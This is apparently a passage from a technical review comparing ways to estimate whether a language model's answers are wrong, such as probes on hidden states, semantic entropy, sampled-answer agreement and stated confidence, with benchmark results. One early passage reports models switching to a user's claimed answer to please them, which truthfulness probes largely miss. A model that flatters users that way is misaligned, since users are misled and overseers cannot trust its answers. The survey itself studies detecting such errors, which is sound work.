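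In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but the probes failed when the model lied to please the user. To create these lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and stated a different answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

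A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that kind alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general signal for truth exists alongside narrower ones, and that earlier probes missed it because their training data was too narrow. This is good evidence against the claim that no general signal exists. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, while someone who uses a probe on real questions can't be sure that its training data included every kind of error they will encounter.

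Kadavath and colleagues' results on word problems are more relevant to that problem, because neither of their training sets contained any. Training on four kinds of task instead of one raised the AUROC on word problems from 0.624 to 0.752, which was still well below the scores on the kinds of task used in training.

The failure on answers that please the user is a particular concern for chatbots. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these answers better in the original Llama models than in the versions trained to act as assistants. For the 70B model, the AUROC was 0.74 in the original and 0.62 in the assistant version. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a probe throughout conversations with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, without retraining it after the first answer, and found that the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe may show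 which answer the model has settled on, which is little help if a user has talked the model into a wrong one.

Programming suits probes well because a computer can mark the answers by running tests. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), used four open-weight models and reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 at predicting whether a program was correct. Combining hidden states from many tokens did not consistently improve on using a single token. When a program was known to be wrong, the best version of the method ranked a faulty line among its top three candidates 81% of the time. But performance tended to drop on real-world software projects, so transfer remains a problem even when answers are easy to check.

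### What it takes to use a probe

A probe adds almost no computation, because the model already calculates the hidden states when it answers. It needs only one pass through the model, and a linear probe then adds a few thousand multiplications. Orgad and colleagues read the state at the exact answer, which takes more computation because they used a language model to find the answer within the reply.

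The larger expense is marking the training answers. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but a law firm would need lawyers to check hundreds or thousands of replies. Orgad and colleagues think probes for a single task could still be valuable in fields such as medicine and law. This seems reasonable if the firm keeps asking the same kinds of question, because the probe doesn't have to transfer to very different ones. The firm would need to keep marking a sample of new answers to notice when the probe stops working.

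Each probe also works with only one model, because the same position in two models' hidden states doesn't mean the same thing. *Grounding Probes* adds that a probe depends on the layer and the numerical precision too. It reports that extracting new hidden states takes under an hour per model on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus a search for the best layer if the design is unfamiliar. Making a new probe therefore takes little work if the old marks still apply, as they do for a fixed set of true and false statements. A probe for a model's own answers usually needs new marks as well, because a new model gives different answers.

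### EigenScore: ten answers and no marks

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden states across several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. When the model's confidence is high, the answers should mean roughly the same thing and have similar hidden states, which should differ more when its confidence is low.

Their method draws ten answers and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. It subtracts each state's average from its numbers, then multiplies every state by every other to get a table of how closely they match. The eigenvalues of this table measure how much the states vary in different directions. The uncertainty score, called EigenScore, is

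EigenScore = (1/K) × (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_K)

where K is the number of answers and each λ is an eigenvalue, after adding 0.001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

Suppose there are two answers, each with a hidden state of length 1. If the states are identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and EigenScore is (ln 2.001 + ln 0.001) / 2, or about −3.1. If the states are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0. A higher score means more disagreement. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" should have similar hidden states, so the difference in wording alone shouldn't make them count as different answers.

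Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on two LLaMA models and OPT-6.7B. On two reading-comprehension tests, its AUROC was up to 5.6 and 8.9 points higher than that of a method comparing the answers' wording. On trivia, where most answers are one or two words, average log-probability did best.

EigenScore can miss mistakes that the model repeats, because ten matching wrong answers look the same as ten matching right ones. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by limiting extreme values in the second-to-last layer while the model writes, which makes it less likely to repeat itself with false confidence. Drawing ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, LLM-Check, that avoids the extra computation by comparing the hidden states of tokens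 within a single answer.

Someone who can sample ten answers from a model may not need its hidden states to detect errors. The main comparison in *INSIDE* left out semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. It therefore doesn't show how much of EigenScore's advantage over word matching comes from using hidden states and how much comes from comparing meanings instead of words.

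## Semantic entropy: estimating uncertainty from repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A researcher asks the model the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested it on more models and subjects. One version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models that return neither hidden states nor log-probabilities.

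### Meanings instead of wordings

The formula resembles the one for token entropy, but the sum runs over groups of answers:

H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where C is a group of answers with the same meaning and p(C) is that group's share of the total. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times and says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or 2.30.

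Entropy over exact wordings can give a very different result.

| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times, "Melbourne" once | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Australia's capital is Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once | 1.28 | 0 |

The model in the second row gave the same answer every time, but entropy over wordings makes it look more uncertain than the model in the first row. The problem gets worse with longer answers, since there are more ways to phrase them.

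Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. They first attach the question to each answer, because "Canberra" alone is not a claim. A small language model called DeBERTa then tests for entailment in both directions. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match.

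### Counting answers or weighting them

The original version calculates a group's share by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, so it needs log-probabilities. The discrete version just counts the answers.

Suppose a researcher samples the answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney", to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two Canberra answers make up 0.7 of the total 0.8, or 87.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.38. The discrete version uses the share of answers instead, two out of three for Canberra, which gives 0.64. The two versions converge as the number of samples grows, because the model produces likely answers more often.

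Farquhar and colleagues needed the discrete version for GPT-4, which did not return log-probabilities when they ran their experiments. Customers of GPT-6 Astra do not get log-probabilities either, so they also need the discrete version. In the version that uses log-probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues adjust for the length of each answer. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, although it has worked in some experiments.

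### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model is randomly sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. An error the model learned from its training data and repeats every time does not count as a confabulation.

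The team tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. The questions came from five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. When a dataset supplied a passage containing the answer, the team left it out to make the questions harder. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and once more at 0.1 to give its best answer. GPT-3.5 grouped the ten answers, and GPT-4 marked the best answer right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

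| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers and their log-probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after it sees the ten answers and up to 20 marked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | Ten answers and their log-probabilities | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | The final hidden state, with 400 marked examples per dataset | 0.687 |

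Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size tested. Farquhar and colleagues report that the discrete version performed about as well, so a customer who can't see log-probabilities seems to lose little by using it.

The ten-point lead over entropy without grouping is strong evidence that grouping helps, since both methods used the same answers. The lead over the probe is weaker evidence against probes in general, because Orgad and colleagues got much better results by reading the hidden state at the exact answer, and 400 examples is a small training set. But the probe got worse when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no marked answers.

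Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy scores the question, a limitation that a probe need not have. In the example with ten answers, a user who received "Canberra" and one who received "Sydney" would both see a score of 0.90. The score can also be high simply because a question has several correct answers.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

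A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs can agree on some and disagree on others, so paragraphs are hard to group by meaning. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each claim into questions.

The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which the team found to be false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The team calculated discrete semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then averaged the result over the six questions. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so the team set the entropy to its maximum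 if more than half of the answers contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear".

This method ranked true and false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely true, and better than a version of P(True). But when a user discarded more than the most doubtful fifth of the claims, the remaining ones were slightly more accurate with P(True). The test had only 45 false claims from 21 biographies, so small differences like this could easily be due to chance.

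The method also takes a lot of computation. Each claim requires 18 new answers, so an average biography with seven claims requires about 130, plus the model calls needed to write the questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that most errors came from the questions, which sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim.

### Answers that partly agree

Even short answers can be hard to group. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a probable confabulation. If the program makes this mistake with just one of ten matching answers, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33.

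Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgments on 300 answers by hand and found them right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule and accepted entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicted the other. A looser rule separates fewer answers that mean the same thing, but it may also merge answers that differ in an important detail. An exact date, for example, might matter in a history exam but probably not in casual conversation.

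Other methods avoid deciding whether two answers are the same. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, ran many of them on the same questions, with five answers per question. Lin, Trivedi and Sun treat the answers as points in a graph, and give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the two answers entail each other. One of their scores is

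U = 1 − (sum of all weights) / M²

where M is the number of answers and the sum includes each answer paired with itself. In the example with six, three and one, the weights add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 out of 100, so U is 0.54. If all the answers agree, U is 0. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get a weight of about 0.5 because the entailment holds in one direction, so they count as a partial disagreement. In Wang and Zhang's tests, this score had an average AUROC of 0.782 on open-ended questions, compared with 0.761 for discrete semantic entropy.

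SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks an answer one sentence at a time. A small model estimates how strongly each of the other sampled answers contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these estimates. If a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, and two of five other versions name a different town, that sentence scores about 0.4. A user can see which sentence is doubtful without the extra questions that Farquhar and colleagues needed. In Wang and Zhang's tests, SelfCheckGPT had an average AUROC of 0.783, the highest of the 11 methods that only compare answers.

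### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model for a confidence level. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as 70% for Canberra and 30% for Sydney. Xiong, Hu and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence level. Wang and Zhang measured average AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.722 for these two approaches when using a single reply, both lower than semantic entropy's. When they asked five times and averaged the confidence for answers with the same meaning, the figures rose to 0.820 and 0.808.

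In a newer format, the model must divide 100% among its candidate answers and "none of the above". This had an AUROC of 0.771 with one reply, slightly higher than semantic entropy with five. Wang and Zhang suggest that having to compare alternatives makes the model less likely to overrate its top answer. Their least successful method in this family looked for phrases such as "I am not very sure" instead of numbers, and had an AUROC of 0.698.

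Stated confidence is already a percentage, while an entropy of 0.90 must be converted into one. But the percentage can be badly wrong. On questions that require combining several facts, the small model Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time when it reasoned first, and its stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. With accuracy that low, an error that large means the model was far too confident. Dividing 100% among the candidate answers cut the error to 20 points. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a speaking style learned in training more than the model's likelihood of being right.

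### Twenty-four methods on four models

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 benchmark covered 24 methods. Some compared answers or asked the model for its confidence. Others examined the model's written reasoning, had several copies of the model debate, or combined different signals. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The first three have open weights, but Wang and Zhang used only the text they produced.

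Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three were open-ended: trivia, questions that combine several facts, and questions in a conversation about a passage. The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-5.1 marked the open-ended answers. The table gives average AUROCs for selected methods.

| Method | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice |
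|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy, five answers | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five answers | 0.783 | Not tested |
| Several candidates with probabilities, one reply | 0.746 | 0.800 |
| Several candidates with probabilities, five replies | 0.820 | 0.848 |
| 100% divided among candidates, five replies | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| T3 | Not tested | 0.858 |

SteerConf repeats a question with prompts that push the model towards more or less caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answers are across these prompts. T3 prompts the model to argue for each option in turn and then weigh all the arguments together, so it works only when the options are known.

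No method did best on every task or model. SteerConf ranked answers best on questions that combine several facts, dividing 100% among candidates did best on trivia, and a method that checks an answer's confidence against that of competing answers did best on the conversations. SteerConf did best on both Qwen models, while asking five times for several candidates did best on GPT-5-mini. SteerConf's percentages were poor on GPT-5-mini, probably because the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

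Some of these rankings are probably unreliable. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the conversation questions correctly, leaving only about 25 wrong answers to detect. The differences among the leading methods on open-ended questions are also too small to matter much in practice. The gain from asking for confidence five times instead of once is more convincing, because it appears in the average for all four approaches that ask for confidence.

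More elaborate methods often did worse. One that compares the steps of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.698 on open-ended questions and 0.502 on multiple choice, which is no better than guessing. Two chains of reasoning can reach the same answer by different steps, so differences between them don't necessarily indicate doubt. A debate among ten copies of the model reached 0.787 on open-ended questions, about the same as SelfCheckGPT. Wang and Zhang think copies in the minority may switch from correct answers to the majority's answer.

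Many methods that compare answers also did worse on GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that the model phrases the same answer in more varied ways, which makes the comparison harder. If so, replacing the small model that compares the answers with a better one might recover some of the lost performance.

### How many answers are enough

A sample of five answers can easily miss an unlikely one. If a model has a 60% chance of answering Canberra, 30% Sydney and 10% Melbourne, five answers will miss Melbourne 59% of the time. The true entropy is 0.90, but the discrete version gives 0.67 on average with five answers and 0.78 with ten. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports the same underestimation in experiments with typical sample sizes.

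An underestimate does not spoil the ranking as long as the doubtful questions still score higher. Ties are a bigger problem. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways, such as four and one or three and two, so hundreds of questions share seven scores. SelfCheckGPT and the graph methods use continuous scores and can separate questions that semantic entropy leaves tied. This may partly explain why they did better in Wang and Zhang's tests, where most methods that compare answers improved with more samples. The *Nature* study used ten answers, so its higher figure for semantic entropy is not directly comparable.

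Ten short answers are cheap to generate, but the method becomes expensive when the model writes pages of reasoning before each one. Grouping adds little cost, since ten answers form at most 45 pairs and DeBERTa is much smaller than the model under test. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the cost by using a better statistical estimate and drawing more answers only for harder questions. Their method matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% of the samples. Semantic entropy probes avoid the repeated answers, but they need the model's hidden states.

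A customer also needs the answers to vary when the same question is repeated. Farquhar and colleagues could set the temperature to 1, but a customer can't do this on a service with fixed sampling settings.

### Wrong answers that the model repeats

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because it measures disagreement between answers. Drawing more samples doesn't help. EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT and the similarity graphs have the same limitation.

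These errors limit how high the AUROC can go. A wrong answer with an entropy of 0 can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half. If f is the share of wrong answers that the model repeats every time, the AUROC cannot exceed

1 − f / 2

even if the method ranks everything else perfectly. If the model repeats 40% of its wrong answers every time, the limit is 0.80.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors, because semantic entropy did better than the linear probe even though the probe can also detect other kinds of error. Their probe was fairly weak, which makes this argument less convincing. Still, the AUROC of 0.790 shows that many of those models' wrong answers varied. Models from 2026 may have a different mix of errors, since better training could remove arbitrary guesses without correcting false beliefs.

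Repeated errors may also be more dangerous. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the study, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic". If a model gives the same wrong dosage every time, a clinic that has staff check only high-entropy answers would miss the error for every patient.

Rewording the question might expose some of these errors, and Farquhar and colleagues propose it as a form of cross-examination. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a method that compares answers to five versions of each question had an AUROC of 0.776, slightly better than semantic entropy and slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT. Rewording can reveal an answer that depends on the question's phrasing, but a model that learned a false fact from its training data will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

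Stated confidence does not depend on disagreement between repeated answers, so a model could in principle repeat a wrong answer and still give it a low probability. The TruthfulQA results fit this idea. Models might be expected to repeat common misconceptions on TruthfulQA questions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.692 and asking once for several candidate answers with probabilities reached 0.800. Semantic entropy was slightly ahead on open-ended questions. However, TruthfulQA was the only multiple-choice test, and seeing the options may have helped the models judge their own answers.

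## Internal-state and output-only estimators compared on the same models

Semantic entropy needs only a model's text, while probes need its hidden states, and both catch many wrong answers. Several research groups have tried both kinds of method on the same models, and their results seem to conflict. Most of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are sorted by whether a method learned from labeled answers, whether the test resembled its training data, and how the researchers decided which answers were wrong.

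### Why full access can't do worse in theory

A model computes its hidden states, turns the last one into probabilities and then draws a token at random. Someone who can run the whole model can therefore do everything a customer can, including asking a question ten times and calculating the semantic entropy of the answers. They can also read the hidden states, and ignore them if they don't help. So the best possible estimator with full access is at least as good as the best possible one that uses only text.

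Statisticians call the general result the data processing inequality:

I(E; T) ≤ I(E; S)

Here E is whether the answer is wrong, S is everything the model computes while answering, T is the text sampled from the model, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The randomness in sampling is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong, so sampling can lose information about E but can't add any.

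The inequality doesn't give the size of the advantage, which could be small. With enough samples, an outsider could work out the probability of every token, and so the logits up to a constant. Since the step from the final hidden state to the logits normally loses nothing, any linear probe on that state has an exact equivalent that uses log-probabilities. But many tokens have probabilities far below one in a million, so nobody could collect enough samples in practice. Earlier layers may also hold information that never reaches the last one.

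Real probes fall well short of the best possible estimator. They learn from few marked answers and may fail on unfamiliar subjects. Repeated sampling needs no marked answers, because every new answer comes from the distribution the researcher wants to measure.

### What ten samples can show

Sampling has its own source of error. If a model gives an answer with true probability p, the standard error of its share among n samples is

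√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model's true share for Canberra is 0.6, ten samples give a standard error of about 0.15, so a measured share of 0.45 or 0.75 would not be surprising. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so forty reduce it to 0.08. A thousand reduce it to 0.015.

This noise also affects the ranking of questions. Suppose a model gives its main answer 60% of the time on one question and 75% of the time on another. With ten samples each, the two shares will be in the wrong order about 17% of the time and tied about 15% of the time. A linear probe always gives the same score for the same hidden state. Its errors come from training, so asking the model again doesn't reduce them.

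### Hidden states without marked answers

The cleanest way to compare the two kinds of access is to train and run both methods without answers marked right or wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, calculated the semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. The probe then learned to predict that label from a single hidden state. Using the trained probe requires only one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question.

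They tested five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, Google searches, biomedical questions and questions about a passage. The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, so the hidden states clearly contain much of what sampling measures. But some of this success was superficial. Many of the biomedical questions call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for different meanings, so a probe could do well on that dataset just by recognizing them.

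Another experiment, with Llama 2 7B, is more convincing. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it hadn't been trained on such passages. Recognizing the type of question can't explain this, because the questions were the same.

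The probes were, however, slightly worse than semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, as one would expect of a method that learns to imitate another. They also need much less computation, since semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much as generating a single answer. A company that has the model's weights and handles millions of questions might accept slightly worse detection for that saving.

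Other methods that don't need marked answers also use hidden states, but less successfully. Density methods record the hidden states of ordinary examples and treat an answer as doubtful if its state lies far from them. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared such methods with many others on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The tasks were translation from French and German, news summarization, and four kinds of question answering.

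A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so they used a measure that allows for degrees of quality. It starts by discarding the outputs with the highest uncertainty scores and tracking the average quality of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, is

PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where each A is the area under the resulting curve. If random discarding gives an area of 0.60, perfect discarding 0.80 and the method 0.74, the PRR is 0.7. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative one is worse. The table gives PRRs over all tasks and both models, grouped by the length of the output.

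| Method | What it uses | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Log-probabilities, one answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | Log-probabilities, several answers | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Similarity graph | Text, several answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance, a density method | Hidden states, one answer | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

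The similarity graph, the pairwise score of Lin, Trivedi and Sun, needs only text, yet it did best on all but the shortest outputs. For those, the model's own probability was enough and required only one answer. Length alone may not explain this pattern, because the tasks also differ with length. Very short outputs are mostly multiple-choice answers, and long ones are mostly translations, summaries and worked mathematics.

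The result has held up on newer models. Ou and colleagues ran tests on trivia, mathematics and programming with models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two leading methods belong to the same family of similarity graphs.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran 46 estimators on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, using four tasks per model. Two of the three density methods were among the five worst estimators in ten of the twelve model-task comparisons. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the same model produces both invented and true answers, so the hidden state of an invented answer needn't look unusual.

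They also found that one internal method, AttentionScore, did well without marked answers. It measures patterns in the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Its average AUROC was comparable to that of the best methods, but its rank varied a lot between tasks. The methods that did well most consistently used token probabilities. One of these, claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the other tokens the model considered would have changed the meaning of the claim.

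No estimator was reliable across all models and tasks. Agnimo and colleagues measured how well the estimators' rankings carried over using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. With the same model but a different task, the average τ was 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs of estimators kept their order. The average was higher, 0.30 to 0.71, when only the model changed. For a clinic choosing an estimator, results from another model on medical questions are therefore a better guide than results from its own model on other questions.

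### Probes for invented details in long answers

Internal methods have a much larger advantage when they are trained on labeled answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model was writing. They asked models for detailed answers about science, famous people, published research and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labeled it as supported or not, counting it as invented if it found too little information.

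A linear probe scores every token with almost no extra computation, and the highest score within a name or date becomes the score for the whole name or date. Obeso and colleagues also tried a stronger version with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained in the earlier layers. They trained their main probes on about 25,000 labeled answers written by five models. The table compares AUROCs on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

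| Test | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long factual answers | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Long medical answers | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
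| Trivia | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe beat both kinds of entropy by 11 to 27 points on long answers, but its lead was less consistent on short ones. With the 8B model, token entropy did slightly better than the probe on trivia, and semantic entropy did slightly better on mathematics. The probe with adapters always did best, but the adapters change the model writing the answer. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalizing differences from the original model's output. The penalty lowered the AUROC on the 8B model's long factual answers only to 0.890.

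Output-only estimators do worse on long answers partly because long texts are hard to compare by meaning, and not just because the samples lack information. This difficulty still puts a customer who has only the text at a disadvantage.

The probes are not dependable, despite their high AUROC. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details in long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the invented details on the 70B model, while semantic entropy caught 39%. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. On a set of hard factual questions, reducing invented answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

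### Training on answers to follow-up questions

Obeso and colleagues compared trained probes with untrained uncertainty scores, so their results don't separate the effect of using hidden states from the effect of training. A customer can also train a predictor on graded answers if the model's text provides usable features. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, get these features by asking the model questions about each of its answers.

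The QueRE method asks a model about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" Some, such as whether the model's responses are free from bias, seem to have little to do with whether a factual answer is correct. The questions don't have to be sensible, because the method doesn't rely on the replies being true. It records the probability of "yes" for each question and fits a linear predictor of correctness to these probabilities, as a probe does with a hidden state.

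QueRE needs log-probabilities in its basic form. Without them, a customer can ask each follow-up question several times and use the share of yeses. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 and lost less than two points of AUROC. They also prove that the fitted predictor approaches the ideal one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to

1/√n + √n/k

where n is the number of marked answers and k is the number of times the customer samples each reply. The second term grows with n, so a customer who marks more answers also has to sample more to benefit from the guarantee. Fifty follow-up questions with ten samples each come to 500 very short replies for every answer checked. The customer can send them in parallel, but a service that charges for reading the original question and answer each time may make this expensive.

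On GPT-4o-mini, QueRE had an AUROC of 0.732 for school mathematics and 0.792 for programming contests, compared with 0.555 and 0.560 for semantic entropy. On GPT-3.5, its lead in mathematics was smaller, at 0.775 to 0.750. QueRE used marked answers in these tests and semantic entropy did not, so the results mostly show that a customer who has marked answers should use them.

More surprisingly, Sam and colleagues report that QueRE often matches or beats predictors trained on hidden states. In their tests on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, it usually did better on open-ended questions. This doesn't contradict the theory, since someone with the weights could ask the same 50 questions and also read the hidden states. But it shows that a small set of well-chosen numbers can be easier to learn from than thousands of unselected ones.

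Sam and colleagues used a fairly weak hidden-state probe in their comparison, though. It read the last token instead of finding the exact answer within the reply. Reading the exact answer had clearly improved Orgad and colleagues' probes, and a similar gain could reverse a close result here. The probe also did not use the 50 extra replies, in which the model could give a different answer.

### Questions unlike the training data

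Trained methods have to work on ungraded questions that may differ from their training questions. To test how well they do this, Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness. On familiar datasets, the two performed about equally well, with average differences of less than three points in either direction. On datasets the probes had not been trained on, the semantic entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, while uncertainty is a property of the model itself and is more similar across subjects.

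Semantic entropy, which needs no training data, beat both kinds of probe on the unfamiliar datasets.

Sam and colleagues found a larger drop with Llama 3 70B. They trained predictors on one set of questions and tested them on another, using Google searches and questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUROCs. The last three methods need no training on marked answers.

| Method | Trained on passages, tested on searches | Trained on searches, tested on passages |
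|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions (QueRE) | 0.896 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.490 | 0.497 |
| One question about confidence, after the answer | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.833 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.666 | 0.501 |

The hidden-state probe did no better than guessing in either direction. QueRE transferred well, but in the second column it was only one point ahead of a single question about the model's confidence, which needs no training. QueRE's transfer may therefore have come mostly from the model's direct judgment of its answer.

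Semantic entropy's 0.501 is also hard to reconcile with the *Nature* study, where it scored about 0.8 with every model family. This may be because Sam and colleagues counted an answer about a passage as right only if it matched the answer key exactly. If the key said "Canberra", a model that always replied "It's Canberra" would be consistent and correct in substance but marked wrong. These figures are better evidence of the difficulty of transferring probes than of how far sampling lags behind QueRE.

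Obeso and colleagues' probes did much better on new material. The training data included no prompts from the medical test, but the linear probe's AUROC was about the same there as on the factual answers it had trained on. It also did well on mathematics, where errors don't involve invented names or dates. The training data covered many subjects and consisted mostly of long answers, which probably left fewer shortcuts for the probe to learn.

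Whether the probes were trained on short or long answers mattered more than the subject of those answers. Short answers are easier to mark, but with the 8B model, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 10 points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones did. That would remove most of the probe's lead over token entropy. Probes trained on long answers lost under 5 points when tested on short ones.

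### Which method leads in which contest

Researchers often describe all of these results as internal access against output-only access. They fit together better as separate contests.

| Contest | Who leads | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has marked answers | Repeated sampling, except on very short outputs, where the answer's own probability does as well | Fairly firm. Four teams found this or something close to it, but some internal signals do well on particular tasks |
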